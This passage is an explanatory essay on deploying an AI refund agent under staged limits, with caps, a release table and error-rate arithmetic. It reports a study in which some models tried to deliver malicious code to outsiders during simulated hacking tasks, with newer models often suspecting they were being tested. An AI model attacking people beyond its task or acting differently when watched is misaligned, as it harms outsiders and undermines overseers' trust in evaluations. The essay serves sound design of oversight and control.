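Here is how these methods might fit together in an online shop that receives 2,000 refund requests a day. The agent has four tools, which look up an order, message the customer, request a refund to the original card, and pass the case to a person. It has no command line and cannot delete anything. The payment software refuses any refund that breaks one of these rules:

- The customer must be logged in. Rabanser and colleagues count opening an account on the strength of a name alone as a violation.
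- The warehouse must have recorded the return.
- Refunds on one order may not add up to more than £50. A cap on each refund would not be enough, because the agent could refund a £500 laptop in ten parts.
- All the agent's refunds together may not exceed a daily limit.

Larger claims go to staff, as does any message that mentions an injury or a lawyer.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Daily limit | Evidence needed to move on |
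|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Handle invented requests in a copy of the shop's systems | None of it real money | Passes tests written by another team, with five runs and several wordings of each |
| Drafts | Propose a decision, which staff approve or change | Nothing without approval | Error rate below 1%, counting wrong refusals as well as wrong payments |
| Small release | Pay up to £20 per order on 5% of requests | £1,500 | A month of audited cases, a successful test of undo, and an attempt by hired testers to defraud it |
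| Full release | Pay up to £50 per order | £30,000 | Regular audits, and a return to simulation and drafts when the model changes |

The cap also reduces the evidence the shop needs. Suppose a request costs £4 when staff handle it and 20p when the agent does, and that staff make no mistakes. If an error costs at most £50, the agent saves money if it gets fewer than 7.6% of requests wrong (3.80/50). By the 3/p rule, the shop would need about 40 requests without an error to show this. If an error could cost £2,000, the limit would be 0.19%, and the shop would need about 1,600 requests without an error.

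The shop in the table sets a stricter limit of 1% because errors also drive away customers. To show that an agent meets this limit, the shop needs 300 drafts without an error. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing 300 error-free drafts, so the shop should plan a longer trial that allows for a few errors.

Some failures remain possible. In Princeton University's illustration, an airline's agent approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of approval, a customer who isn't entitled to a refund and asks three times has a 94% chance of getting one. The shop's payment software blocks such refunds where a fixed rule determines who is entitled to one, but it doesn't prevent the agent from refusing a customer who is entitled. During the small release, staff could review every refusal.

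The agent could also promise a refund that the payment software then blocks. A 2024 Canadian case cited by Princeton University established that Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After Christmas, honest customers might also use up a daily limit by noon, and everyone else would have to wait for staff.

### The case for looser limits

The main objection to such a design is that tight limits remove much of an agent's value. Suppose 80% of refund requests are simple and take staff three minutes each, while the other 20% are above the cap or unusual and take 15 minutes each. An agent that handles only the simple requests saves just 44% of the staff's time.

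Claude's proofs show what an agent can do with more freedom. The work took weeks and included fixing bugs, which would hardly have been possible under the ten-step limit that most agent builders reported to Pan and colleagues. Tolmach and Klaus describe a smaller case, in which an Anthropic manager gave Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts and got back 16 proposed bug fixes. But in the proof project a checker could reject any bad proof, and people can review proposed code changes before adopting them. Both cases are good reasons to give an agent freedom in how it works when someone can check the result before it takes effect. They apply less to refunds, where the agent's decision is itself the result.

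A related argument is that better models will need fewer limits. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking tasks and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
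| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The fall in attempts after Mythos 5 supports the argument, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. By contrast, OpenAI's more capable models made more attempts. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

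GPT-5.5's result of zero is not entirely reassuring either. When it stopped short of an attack, the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. So greater capability alone is not yet a good reason to remove a limit.

A firm can instead loosen each limit once it has evidence about that permission. If the shop raises its cap from £50 to £100, the break-even error rate falls from 7.6% to 3.8%, and the number of error-free cases it needs rises from about 40 to about 80, which it could collect in a day. But those cases have to be refunds between £50 and £100, with staff approving each one, because a good record on small refunds doesn't show how the agent handles larger ones.
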